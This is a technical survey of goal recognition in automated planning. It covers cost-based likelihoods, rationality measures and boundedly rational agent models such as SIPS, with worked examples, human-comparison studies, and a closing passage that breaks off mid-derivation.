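# Inferring Intentions from Imperfect Plans: When Planning Errors Hide an Agent's Goal and When They Reveal It

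## Scoring candidate goals by wasted cost

Goal recognition is the branch of automated planning concerned with inferring an agent's goal, meaning the outcome it is trying to bring about, from its actions. In the standard procedure, an observer lists the candidate goals, specifies the possible actions and their costs, and runs an ordinary planning program for each goal. A goal scores well if the actions seen so far fit into a low-cost plan for it, and poorly if they amount to a detour. The observer needs these actions and costs, but no library of typical behaviour.

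*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gave the procedure its usual form. For each goal, the program finds the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not contain them all in the observed order. It then converts the difference between the two costs into a probability. Ramírez and Geffner's stricter 2009 version kept a goal only if some lowest-cost plan for that goal contained everything the agent had done, so a single wasted step could rule out the true goal.

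### The cost-difference formula

Write Δ for the cost of the cheapest plan with the observed actions minus the cost of the cheapest plan without them. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of a plan falls exponentially as its cost rises, and they let the best plan of each kind stand for all the others of its kind. The chance of seeing observations O from an agent with goal G is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

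The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each score by the goal's prior probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. The rate parameter β is a positive number that sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to keep its costs low. When β is near zero, every goal scores about one half whatever the agent does, but when β is large, even a small difference in cost pushes a score close to zero or one.

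Take a walker who is heading for one of two destinations, A or B, and can reach either of them by two roads; call this the two-road example. The walker first steps to R, which is on the lower-cost road to B and the higher-cost road to A. For a walker bound for A, the best route through R costs two units more than the best route that avoids it, so Δ is 2 and, with β at 1, A scores 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. For B, Δ is −2 and the score is 0.881. These two scores happen to sum to one, so if A and B were equally likely at the outset, the scores are also the final probabilities, which give odds of about 7.4 to 1 for B.

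This reading of the step assumes that the walker is noisy-rational, meaning they know each road's cost and make random mistakes, but make costlier mistakes less often. The 0.119 is the probability that such a walker would take R by mistake when heading for A. If β is 0.1, mistakes are common, and the same step yields 0.450 for A and 0.550 for B, which is hardly any evidence about the goal.

Observers have to compare plan costs within each goal, because picking the goal with the lowest-cost matching plan would favour goals that are low-cost to reach anyway. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives an example with agents that break tasks into subtasks. One goal has the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations, but an agent with that goal would have had to pass up an even lower-cost plan to produce them. A recogniser that minimises plan cost picks this goal,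 while one that uses the full likelihood can pick the other goal, under which the behaviour is more likely.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate their score with a walk on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, where straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The agent reaches E by a route that is not a shortest path to any of them, so the 2009 test would have rejected all six. Under the graded score, A, B and C lead until step 3, C and D lead after step 7, and E alone leads after step 11. After step 6, reaching A costs 7 + 3√2 (about 11.2) with the observed moves and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.1) without them, a difference of 3.2. For C the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, these differences give A a score of 0.04 and C a score of 0.30.

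Their experiments cover six domains, from stacking lettered blocks to kitchen activities, but the hidden plans were inefficient in only two, the campus and kitchen problems. With a planning program that finds true minimum costs, the true goal in these two domains was always among the top-ranked ones once the program had half of the agent's actions. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the campus problems had only two candidate goals and the kitchen problems three, and in the kitchen problems an average of 1.47 goals tied for first place even when every action was visible.

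Using one best plan to represent all of them can also distort the likelihood. Suppose a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost, and only one contains the observed actions. An agent choosing evenly among them would produce those actions a quarter of the time, but the formula gives one half, because it compares only the best costs and ignores how many plans achieve them. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, keep the sum over plans. In their idealised model, the likelihood is the weight of all sampled plans that extend the observed actions, divided by the weight of all sampled plans for the goal. They use the idea to steer a planning program's own search, and they leave costs out of the likelihood partly to avoid relying on the cost estimates such programs already use.

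### A ratio in place of a difference

Five wasted units look trivial on a journey of 500 and absurd on a journey of 10, yet the cost-difference formula treats them alike. Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring* (2016), therefore divide:

score(G) = (cost of the cheapest plan for G) / (cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observations)

A goal scores 1 if the agent has made no detour on the way to it, and the score falls towards 0 as the detour grows. Rescaling turns the scores into probabilities, with no β to choose. Vered and colleagues also wanted to match human judgement, and earlier work had found that a ratio of this kind agrees with how people read intentions.

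They tested it in a simulated three-dimensional space with six destinations and two paths to each, one near-optimal and one with a detour that passed close to other destinations. Nineteen people ranked the destinations as the same paths unfolded. On the detours, people's rankings generally worsened more than the program's, and the program improved on some measures. People seem to rely more heavily on the assumption of efficiency than the formula does. The ratio also outperformed a cost difference on all three of the paper's measures, but the comparison was narrow. It used twelve paths in one environment, and the paper describes the cost-difference score as inversely proportional to the absolute difference in cost, which is not the exponential formula above.

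### Why the route drops out

On a map, most of what the observer records doesn't affect the ranking. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) begin by replacing the awkward term in Δ, the cost of the cheapest plan that avoids the observed actions, with the cost of the cheapest plan overall. The result is the wasted cost, which is how much more the cheapest plan containing the observed actions costs than the cheapest plan for the same goal. If the agent has wasted anything relative to a goal, no cheapest plan for that goal contains its actions, so both subtractions give the same result. They differ only when every cheapest plan for a goal contains the observed actions.

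The step to R is a case of that kind for B. The wasted cost is 2 for A and 0 for B, so the scores become 0.119 and 0.500, or 0.193 and 0.807 after rescaling. B still leads, but by less. The order of the goals can change only if the observations are optimal for several goals and unavoidable for at least one of them. In Masters and Sardina's example, a passenger boards the London Underground's Circle Line at Edgware Road and is then seen at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street are all further along the line and have the same wasted cost, so they tie. The original formula ranks King's Cross first, because going round the other way would have cost most for that station. Under a noisy-rational model this preference is correct but nearly worthless, because a passenger bound for any of the three would rarely set off in the wrong direction.

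Their main result follows from splitting the journey in two. The cheapest route to a goal through all the sightings consists of the stretch up to the latest sighting, followed by the cheapest route from there. The stretch already walked costs the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. The ranking depends only on

(cost from the current position to G) − (cost from the start to G)

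and the goal with the lowest value comes first. An airport guard who knows which door someone came in by, and where that person stands now, can rank the boarding gates just as if cameras had followed every step.

From the same expression Masters and Sardina derive a radius of maximum probability, a distance from a goal within which that goal is certain to rank first if all goals were equally likely beforehand. Let the goal lie at distance a from the start, a rival at distance b, and let the two be c apart. On the route between them the ranking tips at the distance r where r − a equals (c − r) − b, so

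r = (c + a − b) / 2

When a goal has several rivals, the observer uses the smallest radius r. In the paper's worked example, one goal is 8 units from the start, the other is 11, and the two are 9 units apart. The radius is 3 for the nearer goal and 6 for the farther one. A goal on the way to another has a radius of zero, because someone approaching it may intend to continue to the other. Outside the radius, there is no guarantee either way.

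All of this holds only if the observer can learn everything relevant from the agent's current position. Suppose a car has 10 litres of petrol, and one destination takes 8 litres to reach and another takes 12. The argument fails here because the route to the second destination includes a filling station, and the car's position does not reveal how much petrol is in the tank. The method is still used where position is enough. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) adopts it for an observer who sees the agent only occasionally, but adds up the cost differences from one sighting to the next to cope with inefficient agents.

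That change suggests a weakness in the method. If the scores don't depend on the route, the candidate goals are ranked the same for someone who has criss-crossed the terminal for an hour as for someone who walked straight to the same spot.

### Loops and zigzags

*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), another paper from the same year, tests both formulas on agents that waste effort whatever their goal. The setting is a grid with three goals, g1, g2 and g3. The published probabilities imply that the shortest routes to them from the start cost about 12.1, 10.0 and 9.1. The agent walks efficiently towards g1 as far as a cell v, then repeatedly walks in a circle back to v. Each circle costs about 17.7, more than the shortest route from the start to any goal. The table gives the probability of g1 under both formulas and under the repair that Masters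 and Sardina propose.

| Visit to v | Cost difference, β = 0.1 | Cost ratio | Self-modulating, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4200 | 0.4517 | 0.9842 |
| 2nd | 0.4656 | 0.4162 | 0.5752 |
| 3rd | 0.4789 | 0.4060 | 0.4295 |
| 10th | 0.4820 | 0.3929 | 0.3383 |

The cost-difference column rises. The more pointlessly the agent behaves, the surer the observer becomes that it wants g1.

On the first visit to v, the agent has wasted nothing if it wants g1, about 4.1 units if it wants g2 and 8.8 if it wants g3. At β = 0.1 the scores are 0.500, 0.398 and 0.293, which rescale to 0.420, 0.334 and 0.246. One circle adds 17.7 units to the waste under each goal, and the scores fall to 0.146, 0.102 and 0.066. All three goals now explain the path poorly, as they should. But the ratio of g1's score to g2's has risen from 1.26 to 1.44. Rescaling preserves the ratios between scores and discards their overall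 level, so the circle makes g1 look more likely relative to g2.

The anomaly comes from the 1 in the denominator of 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)). When the exponential term is close to 1, the added 1 reduces the contrast between goals. As the term grows, the added 1 matters less, and the ratio approaches the value it would have without it, here 1.51. Masters and Sardina prove that, in general, the leading goal's probability rises whenever waste grows by the same amount for every goal. In this example, it cannot rise above 0.4820. At β = 1, the value in Ramírez's thesis and code, the same anomaly raises the probability only slightly, from 0.9693 to 0.9842.

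At that setting, the problem appears on a different path. The agent again heads for g1 as far as v, then veers off through cells w, x, y and z. The top-ranked goal is g1 at v with probability 0.969, g3 at w with 0.984, g2 at x with 0.605, g1 again at y with 0.995 and g3 at z with 0.607. Past steps cancel from the comparison, so each new position can overturn the ranking, and β = 1 turns modest gaps in waste into near-certainty. At y, the best route to g1 that includes the steps already taken costs over two and a half times as much as the shortest route, so no sensible agent heading for g1 would be there. The formula still gives g1 a probability of 0.995 because the next-best goal would involve about 5.3 more units of waste, which makes it about e^5.3, or 200, times less likely.

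The ratio formula lowers the probability of g1 as the agent circles at v, but the probabilities converge to the wrong values. If a goal's shortest route costs d and the agent has wasted w, the score is d/(d + w). As w grows equally for every goal, the scores approach d/w, so the probabilities become proportional to the goals' distances from the start. On this grid they approach 0.388, 0.321 and 0.291 wherever the agent is, and the farthest goal ranks first only because it is far away. Even circling at the starting cell raises g1 from 0.333 to 0.361 and then to 0.370. At z on the zigzag, the ratio formula ranks g1 first with 0.356, while the cost-difference formula ranks it last with 0.020. The ratio formula also gives g1 only 0.452 at v when the agent follows a perfect path to it, which is too low to trigger an alarm set at one half.

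### Measuring how wasteful the agent is

A repair has to recognise waste without knowing the goal. Masters and Sardina's kitchen example shows when this is possible. The candidate goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Someone who peels potatoes and fills a pan is wasting effort on two of the three, which means little, since progress towards one goal usually looks like waste for the others. Someone who heats the oven is wasting effort on all three. Their rationality measure accordingly takes the most charitable reading available:

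RM = the largest value, over all candidate goals, of (cheapest plan) / (cheapest plan containing the observations)

This is the highest of the ratio formula's scores before rescaling. It equals 1 as long as the agent is on an optimal path to at least one goal on the list, and falls below 1 otherwise.

The new formula drops the troublesome 1 and lets the measure set β:

P(G | O) is proportional to e^(−βΔ), with β = RM^γ

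The constant γ controls how fast confidence falls, and Masters and Sardina set it to 2. At the first visit to v, RM and β are both 1, and g1 has probability 0.984. After one circle, RM is about 0.41 and β is 0.165. By the tenth visit, β is 0.005 and g1's probability is 0.338, barely above the one third it would have under a uniform distribution. On the zigzag, the goals keep the order they had under the cost-difference formula, but at z the probabilities of the most and least likely goals differ by only 0.07, compared with 0.58 under that formula.

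Their theorem about this flattening is too strong. The gap between any two goals' probabilities does not always shrink when the agent's behaviour becomes costlier for every goal, and their own figures contain counterexamples. After the first circle, the gap between g2 and g3 widens from about 0.016 to 0.156, because g1's probability falls and g2 gains more from this than g3 does. On the zigzag, the step from x to y raises the leading goal's probability from 0.389 to 0.602, although the agent has wasted more by every reading. The odds between any two goals do move towards even when waste grows by the same amount for all goals.

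### What a pointless loop is evidence of

The repair makes two changes that need separate justification. Removing the 1 simply corrects an error. With β fixed at 1, the corrected formula gives g1 a probability of 0.9842 at the first visit to v and at every later one, because a circle multiplies every goal's score by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are rescaled. The same cancellation explains a stronger result in the 2021 journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*. On a map, using the start and the current position now gives the same probabilities as methods that take more computation, whereas the earlier navigation paper had shown only that the ranking was the same.

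A loop that is equally wasteful for every goal carries no information about which goal the agent has, and the efficient steps from the start to v still point to g1. An observer certain that β = 1 would therefore stay at 0.984 however many times the agent circled. Masters and Sardina appeal to the intuition that the system should become more "agnostic", but lowering β in this way is justified only if the observer was unsure about the agent to begin with. The loop is then evidence that the agent tolerates waste, and early progress by such an agent was never strong evidence of its goal.

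In the two-road example, suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the walker is careful (β = 1) or careless (β = 0.1). After the step to R, B has probability 0.881 if the walker is careful and 0.550 if careless, which averages to 0.715. Now the walker makes a circle costing 5 units and returns to R. A careful walker would do this with probability 1/(1 + e^5), about 0.007, and a careless one with probability 0.378. The probability that the walker is careful therefore drops from one half to under 2 per cent, and the probability of B drops to 0.556. B becomes less likely because the observer now gives less weight to the earlier step to R, not because the circle favours A.

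Seen this way, the self-modulating formula stands in for an explicit belief about β. It has no prior, so one circle lowers the measure as much for an agent with years of efficient walking as for a stranger, unless the observer carries the measure over from earlier encounters, as Masters and Sardina suggest. The measure also never recovers if the agent stops circling and walks straight to g1, because the circle still counts toward the cost of the best route. Masters and Sardina leave that problem for future work.

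An agent's actions can also look wasteful under every candidate goal for reasons other than carelessness. The cook who heats the oven may be making a roast, which isn't on the list of candidates. The observer should then lower the probabilities of eggs, potatoes and soup together, and making those probabilities more equal doesn't do this. The agent's costs may also differ from the ones the observer assumed. Finally, the agent's way of planning may lead to systematic errors. For example, a walker who sees only the first stretch of each of two roads may take the higher-cost one every morning, but no value of β in the noisy-rational model makes that road the more frequent choice.

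## Modelling an agent that searches only so far

Someone who shuts the front door and then remembers that the keys are on the kitchen table has made a systematic error of this kind. Under the noisy-rational model, the error can only be a rare fluke. Being locked out all day is much worse than taking a slightly slower road to work, so it should happen far less often. A better explanation is that the person never thought as far ahead as coming home. In that case, the chance of the mistake depends on how far ahead the problem lies, and a serious problem can be as easy to overlook as a minor one.

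A random-noise model also treats each wrong step as an independent error. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) compare someone who turns back for their keys after one step with someone who gets as far as the bus stop. Turning back after one step looks like a slip, while walking all the way to the bus stop looks like the result of a bad plan. Suppose the bus stop is five steps away. Each step adds two units of walking, one out and one back, and a noisy-rational walker with β = 1, choosing between going on and turning back, goes on with probability 0.119. The probability of doing so five times in a row is about 1 in 42,000, whereas a single failure to think of the keys would explain all five steps.

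The noisy-rational model also does not account for how hard a good option is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in three mazes. In the first, the agent walks to a blue star, the only one it can reach. In the second, it can reach both the blue star and an orange one, and it chooses the orange. In the third, the route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer, and the agent goes to the blue star. No choice of rewards for the two stars makes all three walks optimal. Noise doesn't explain the switch, because each option has the same true value in the second and third mazes. An agent that can look only a few moves ahead would behave this way.

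### An agent that plans in stages

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore put the randomness into the planning and leave the acting alone. Their agent is a limited-search planner. At each moment it does the following:

1. If its current plan still covers the situation, it takes the next action in the plan and does no further thinking.
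2. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, it draws a search budget, which is the largest number of states it will examine this time.
3. It searches forward from where it is, usually examining the most promising state next.
4. When it reaches the goal or exhausts the budget, it adds the path to the last state it examined to its plan, and starts walking.

The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution. After each state, the agent chooses to continue with probability q and to stop otherwise, and the search ends the r-th time it chooses to stop. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the values in most of the tests, the average budget is 38 states, but about one search in ten ends before the tenth state. Medium budgets are the most common because very long searches take too much computation and very short ones achieve little.

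The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard best-first method. A* ranks each state s by an estimate of the total cost of a plan that passes through it,

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s and h(s, g) is a heuristic, a quick guess at the cost of going on from s to the goal g. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest f. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to e^(−f/γ). At γ = 0.1, a state that looks one unit better is about 22,000 times as likely to come next, so the noise does little except settle near-ties. At γ = 0.5 the factor is only 7.4.

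Most of the interesting mistakes come from the heuristic and the search budget together. Suppose the agent is in a maze with locked doors, and its heuristic measures the distance to the goal as if there were no walls or doors. A square just behind the nearest door then looks like progress, even if opening that door uses up the agent's only key and a second locked door lies beyond it. A long search would reveal the problem, but an agent that searches only briefly will use its key on the first door and get stuck at the second.

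An observer can learn about the agent's goal from this mistake, because only an agent that wanted what lay behind those doors would have made it. A random slip has no such connection with the goal. Some earlier models of short-sighted agents also lose the connection, because they give no value to anything beyond a fixed horizon. If the only reward in the maze is the prize at the end, such an agent has no reason to go one way or another until the prize is within range. The heuristic gives Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent a direction even when the goal is far beyond its search.

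### Following many hypotheses at once

To infer the goal exactly, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of partial plans that could have led to the behaviour. That problem is intractable, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) uses a sample instead. The observer starts with a set of hypotheses, called particles, each of which combines a possible goal with a partial plan that an agent with that goal might be following. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used ten particles per goal in their accuracy tests.

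When a new observation arrives, the program moves every hypothetical agent forward one step. To save computation, it runs the planner only for agents whose plans have run out or no longer fit the situation. It then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, and adds up the weights for each goal to get that goal's current probability.

The hypothetical agents follow their plans exactly, so the program allows for small errors in what the observer sees. Otherwise, a single mismatch would eliminate a hypothesis. For positions on a grid, the assumed error has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a hypothesis that places the agent one square from its observed position gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of an exact match.

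After a while, a few hypotheses may hold nearly all the weight. The program then copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones, so it can drop the true goal early if the agent began badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues counter this with two kinds of "rejuvenation". One proposes a goal close to where the agent is now, which can bring back a dropped goal. The other finds roughly where a hypothetical agent diverged from the real one and plans again from there. The program uses a standard acceptance rule to decide whether to keep each proposal, so that the sample still approximates the correct probabilities. The inferences about badly failed plans needed rejuvenation, but it is slow and hard to tune, and the accuracy tests did not use it.

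### Doors, keys and gems

The main test is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door, so a careless agent can make a gem permanently unreachable. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It picks up one key, ignores two others at the bottom of the maze, and uses its key on the first door, leaving it unable to open the second. SIPS rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door, and settles on blue as the agent turns towards the blue gem's first door. It still infers blue after the agent gets stuck.

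The other methods fail here in different ways. The noisy-rational model gives the red gem the highest probability throughout, partly because it predicts quicker progress towards nearer goals, and its probabilities stop changing once no gem is reachable. At that point, a method that scores goals by wasted cost gives all three gems the same probability, including the red one it had already ruled out, because it assumes that a plan to the true goal always exists. On a second failed attempt at the blue gem, the same method selects the yellow gem, the only one the agent can still get.

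Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to judge ten walks through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, at every sixth step. The average human judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the noisy-rational model. On one walk with a long detour, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The pilot was small, with eight people according to the main text and five according to the supplement. The noisy-rational model had the lower correlations even though it had access to the test walks in advance when it computed its values, and even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set its noise level to bring its answers closer to the human range.

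The next table shows accuracy, rather than agreement with people, at the halfway point of walks and plans by simulated limited-search agents. Each cell gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first, then the average probability the method gave to the true goal. The noisy-rational model again had its advance access, without which it did no better than guessing in two of the four domains.

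| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Noisy-rational | Wasted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.48 | 1.00, 0.35 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.75, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.36 | 0.70, 0.38 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.77, 0.29 | 1.00, 0.77 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.23 | 1.00, 0.99 |

SIPS had an advantage in this comparison because the agent's behaviour was generated by the same model that SIPS uses. Even so, the wasted-cost method ranked the true goal first more often in three of the four domains. It did so every time in the taxi domain, but it gave the true goal a probability of only 0.35, barely above the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among three goals. SIPS gave the true goal a higher probability in every domain but the last. It was also faster. In the server domain, it took about 27 seconds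 per step, compared with 330 for the wasted-cost method, which has to find a new best plan for every goal each time the agent moves.

These results suggest that modelling limited search matters most when plans fail outright or involve a lot of backtracking. Most of the domains don't allow irreversible failure, and in those the simpler method does well if the observer has enough computing time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then changed the agents but kept the observer's assumptions the same. Three-quarters of the way through each problem, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 73 per cent of the gem problems and 87 per cent of the block problems when its assumptions were right. The figures fell to 53 and 70 per cent for agents whose average budget was 8 states instead of 38. They were 58 and 82 per cent for noisy-rational agents, 80 per cent in both domains for agents that planned perfectly, and 79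 and 73 per cent for five human volunteers.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the agents' own behaviour, whatever the observer assumes about them. One set of block-stacking agents judged progress only by counting the unfinished parts of the goal. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 43 per cent of their problems when it assumed the wrong heuristic, and in 37 per cent when it assumed the right one in a separate set of runs. These agents behaved so erratically that their actions revealed little about their goals.

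### Slips, bad plans and mistaken goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent always carries out its plan and never forgets its goal. Alanqary and colleagues drop both assumptions, so their agent can go wrong in three ways. At each step, it has a small chance of swapping its goal for a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it means to build, and it may swap back later. It can plan badly by running out of search budget, as before. It can also take a different available action from the one it planned.

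Alanqary and colleagues' first experiment used videos of 16 walks through the gem maze, in four groups. The agent was efficient in the first group, permanently locked itself away from its gem in the second, corrected a few false steps in the third, and went the wrong way and had to go back for a key in the fourth. They recruited 20 people online and analysed the answers of 18. The videos paused at chosen points so that participants could select the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal, and better guesses earned more pay. The goals were too simple to confuse, so the full model here allowed only for bad plans and slips. It correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87, higher than a model without bad plans, a model without slips, or a noisy-rational model.

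In the clearest example, the agent is walking towards the red gem. At step 8 it uses a key to open the first door on the way, when it should have collected two more keys first. After that it cannot get the gem. Participants could see this, but they recognised red as the goal at that same step, because the mistake was their best evidence for it. The full model also inferred red at step 8. The noisy-rational model instead lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

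Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model's settings to the human answers, so the correlation of 0.87 partly reflects that fitting. The full model still did better than the others at nearly all the other settings they checked. The noisy-rational model fitted best at the most extreme of the six noise levels they tried, because it could account for the failed plans only by assuming an agent that barely pursued its goal. At that level, the agent prefers a step towards its gem to a step away from it by odds of only about 1.3 to 1.

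On the walks with slips, the full model matched people slightly less well than the two models whose only mistakes were wrong actions. This may be because the full model allows for both slips and bad plans, so it has to divide probability between them whenever a false step could be either. The two models with only wrong actions did much worse than the full model on bad plans, and the model without slips did much worse on slips.

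In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five English words. There were again 16 sequences, and each participant saw ten. Alanqary and colleagues analysed responses from 27 of the 32 people they recruited. In one sequence, the agent spells "paer". People identified the word as "pear" as soon as the four letters were stacked, and stayed confident when the agent went back to correct the order. The noisy-rational model gave a higher probability to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

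The full model's overall correlation was 0.86, again the highest. But other models did slightly better on the sequences with bad plans and on those with slips, and the noisy-rational model did surprisingly well on bad plans. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because the agents had to undo only one or two moves. The bus-stop calculation is consistent with this, since one wasted step is believable as an accident but five are not. When they fitted the settings separately to every sequence in a workshop version of the study, the correlations rose only to 0.88 and 0.89.

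At the end, participants also said whether they had noticed a mistake in the last two sequences. Nobody reported one that wasn't there. When there was a mistake, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze and 70 per cent in the block task, but people correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. So an observer can allow for an error without being able to identify it.

### Infants who help after a failed action

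The ability to see a goal behind an unsuccessful action appears early in life. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), 18-month-olds watched an adult run into difficulties, such as dropping an object and reaching for it in vain, or bumping into a closed cabinet with his hands full. In the control condition the adult had no such difficulty; for example, he threw the object away on purpose and did not reach for it. The review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru also help in situations like these, though how often varies.

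The infants did not help in every task. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, reviewed the ten tasks and found a clear difference between the two conditions in six. In a seventh, the adult had a row of clips on a board and three left over. Infants put the three on the board whether or not he had tried to, perhaps because the row suggested that they belonged there. In the other three tasks, the goal seems obvious, but the infants rarely helped. The adult reached for his own cap, tried to sit on a chair with a bottle on it, or reached for blocks that he needed a rake to get. Bridgers and Gweon suggest that the infants may not have known how to help, or whether they were allowed to touch the cap. If so, an infant who doesn't help may still have understood the goal.

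It is unclear how much the infants understood. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* points out that the adult in the control condition had neither interest in the object nor need of it, so infants may have responded only to his interest. Even then, they would have been judging what he wanted. A bigger limitation is that the difficulties in these tasks were mostly slips and obstacles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that infants understand failed plans, but it doesn't show that infants can recognise when someone has failed to think far enough ahead.

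### Inferring the search budget from behaviour

SIPS takes the typical search budget as given, whereas Jacob and colleagues use behaviour to estimate both it and the agent's reward function, which gives each outcome a number. In their model, each agent or group of agents draws a budget from its own distribution before acting. The program searches for the rewards and budget distributions that together make the observed actions most likely, averaging over the unobserved budgets.

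Doing this for every possible budget takes little extra computation, provided that the agent uses an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search ten moves deep passes through depths one to nine on the way, so a single run yields the predictions for all ten budgets.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The fitted model predicted 44 per cent of their next moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a noisy-rational model and 16 per cent for a model that assumed a depth of 20 for everyone. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and they attributed its remaining errors to its estimates of the rewards. This is discouraging for an observer who mainly wants to know the goal, since these were ideal conditions in which the model's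 account of the agents was correct.

The gains in prediction are much smaller for human behaviour. One dataset comes from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will understand a word. With a separate budget for each skill level, the model identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a noisy-rational version. With a separate budget for each difficulty level, it did slightly worse than the noisy-rational version, at 82.7 per cent compared with 83.5 per cent. In chess, with a separate budget for each level of playing strength, it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for an established model that adjusts how strongly the search relies on first impressions.

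The budgets themselves are more persuasive evidence that the model measures something real about how much people think. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, for players who faced stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest pairs appeared to use words literally, while the stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. However, the chess study does not test goal inference, because every player's goal was to win.

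### Later models

Two recent papers extend this approach. An observer with a fixed list of goals will misread the cook from the previous section who heats the oven for a roast. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a version of SIPS that first guesses possible goals from what the agent has done, then tests each guess by inverse planning. Its guesses overlapped with people's by 0.33 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Exact inference scored 0.31 and guessing without the test scored 0.30 to 0.32, so the advantage is small. The advantage was clearer when some of the guesses would have made the agent's behaviour irrational. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) writes each candidate goal as a short computer program, which a robot can then use to imitate a task. It allows for imperfections in both the demonstrator's choice of steps and their movements.

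Other versions change how the observer scores an action. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) uses a policy, which assigns a probability to every action the agent could take, and tries every combination of goal, belief and starting situation. This took 0.1 seconds per action for 120 combinations and up to 20 seconds for more than 5,000. Comparisons with people have also extended to physical tasks. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people saw an agent act on building blocks and judged which of two structures it meant to build, or which action it would take. Their answers correlated with the paper's model at 0.88.

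The second direction is to infer the agent's limits. In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues' *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), an agent plans perfectly, but in a simplified world that leaves out things it hasn't attended to. A driver who ignores ice will take a route that would be sensible on a road without ice. The observer knows the driver's rewards and tries to work out what the driver tends to overlook.

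Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an observer could explain a driver's behaviour without modelling attention. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a noisy-rational model that could give the driver an extra reward for driving on it. The fitted driver was too erratic, sometimes missed the destination, and mostly used one of the two icy patches that the original driver had used about equally. The extra reward could not reproduce the effect of failing to notice the ice.

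Some oversights are harder to detect than others. In the same simulated world, the program could accurately estimate a driver's tendency to ignore traffic cones, but had more trouble estimating the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so high that even a driver inclined to ignore them usually pays attention, so the tendency rarely affects the route. In a more realistic simulator, the program needed at least 12 minutes of driving to estimate a driver's biases. All the drivers were simulated.

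In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) ask which environments would let an observer learn how far someone plans ahead. Their simulated agents click on a branching diagram to reveal hidden rewards, with a small penalty for each click, and then choose a path. There are three kinds of agent, which look one, two or three levels ahead. In a diagram with two levels, all three kinds behave alike, so the observer can only guess which is which. With six levels, the observer identifies the right kind 72 per cent of the time. The walker's first step in the two-road example is likewise a very shallow test of how far the walker plans ahead.

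### The first step again, with a short-sighted walker

In the two-road example, the step to R has so far counted as evidence for B, because R is on the longer road to A. Now suppose that R is closer to A in a straight line than the first junction on the other road is, but the road from R to A winds. Similarly, the other junction is closer to B in a straight line, but the road from there to B winds. A short-sighted walker looks only as far as the next junction on each road and estimates the remaining distance as a straight line. This walker always goes to R when heading for A and never does when heading for B.

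Let m be the probability, before the first step, that the walker is short-sighted. Otherwise the walker is noisy-rational with β = 1, as before. Then

P(R | A) = 0.119(1 − m) + m

P(R | B) = 0.881(1 − m)

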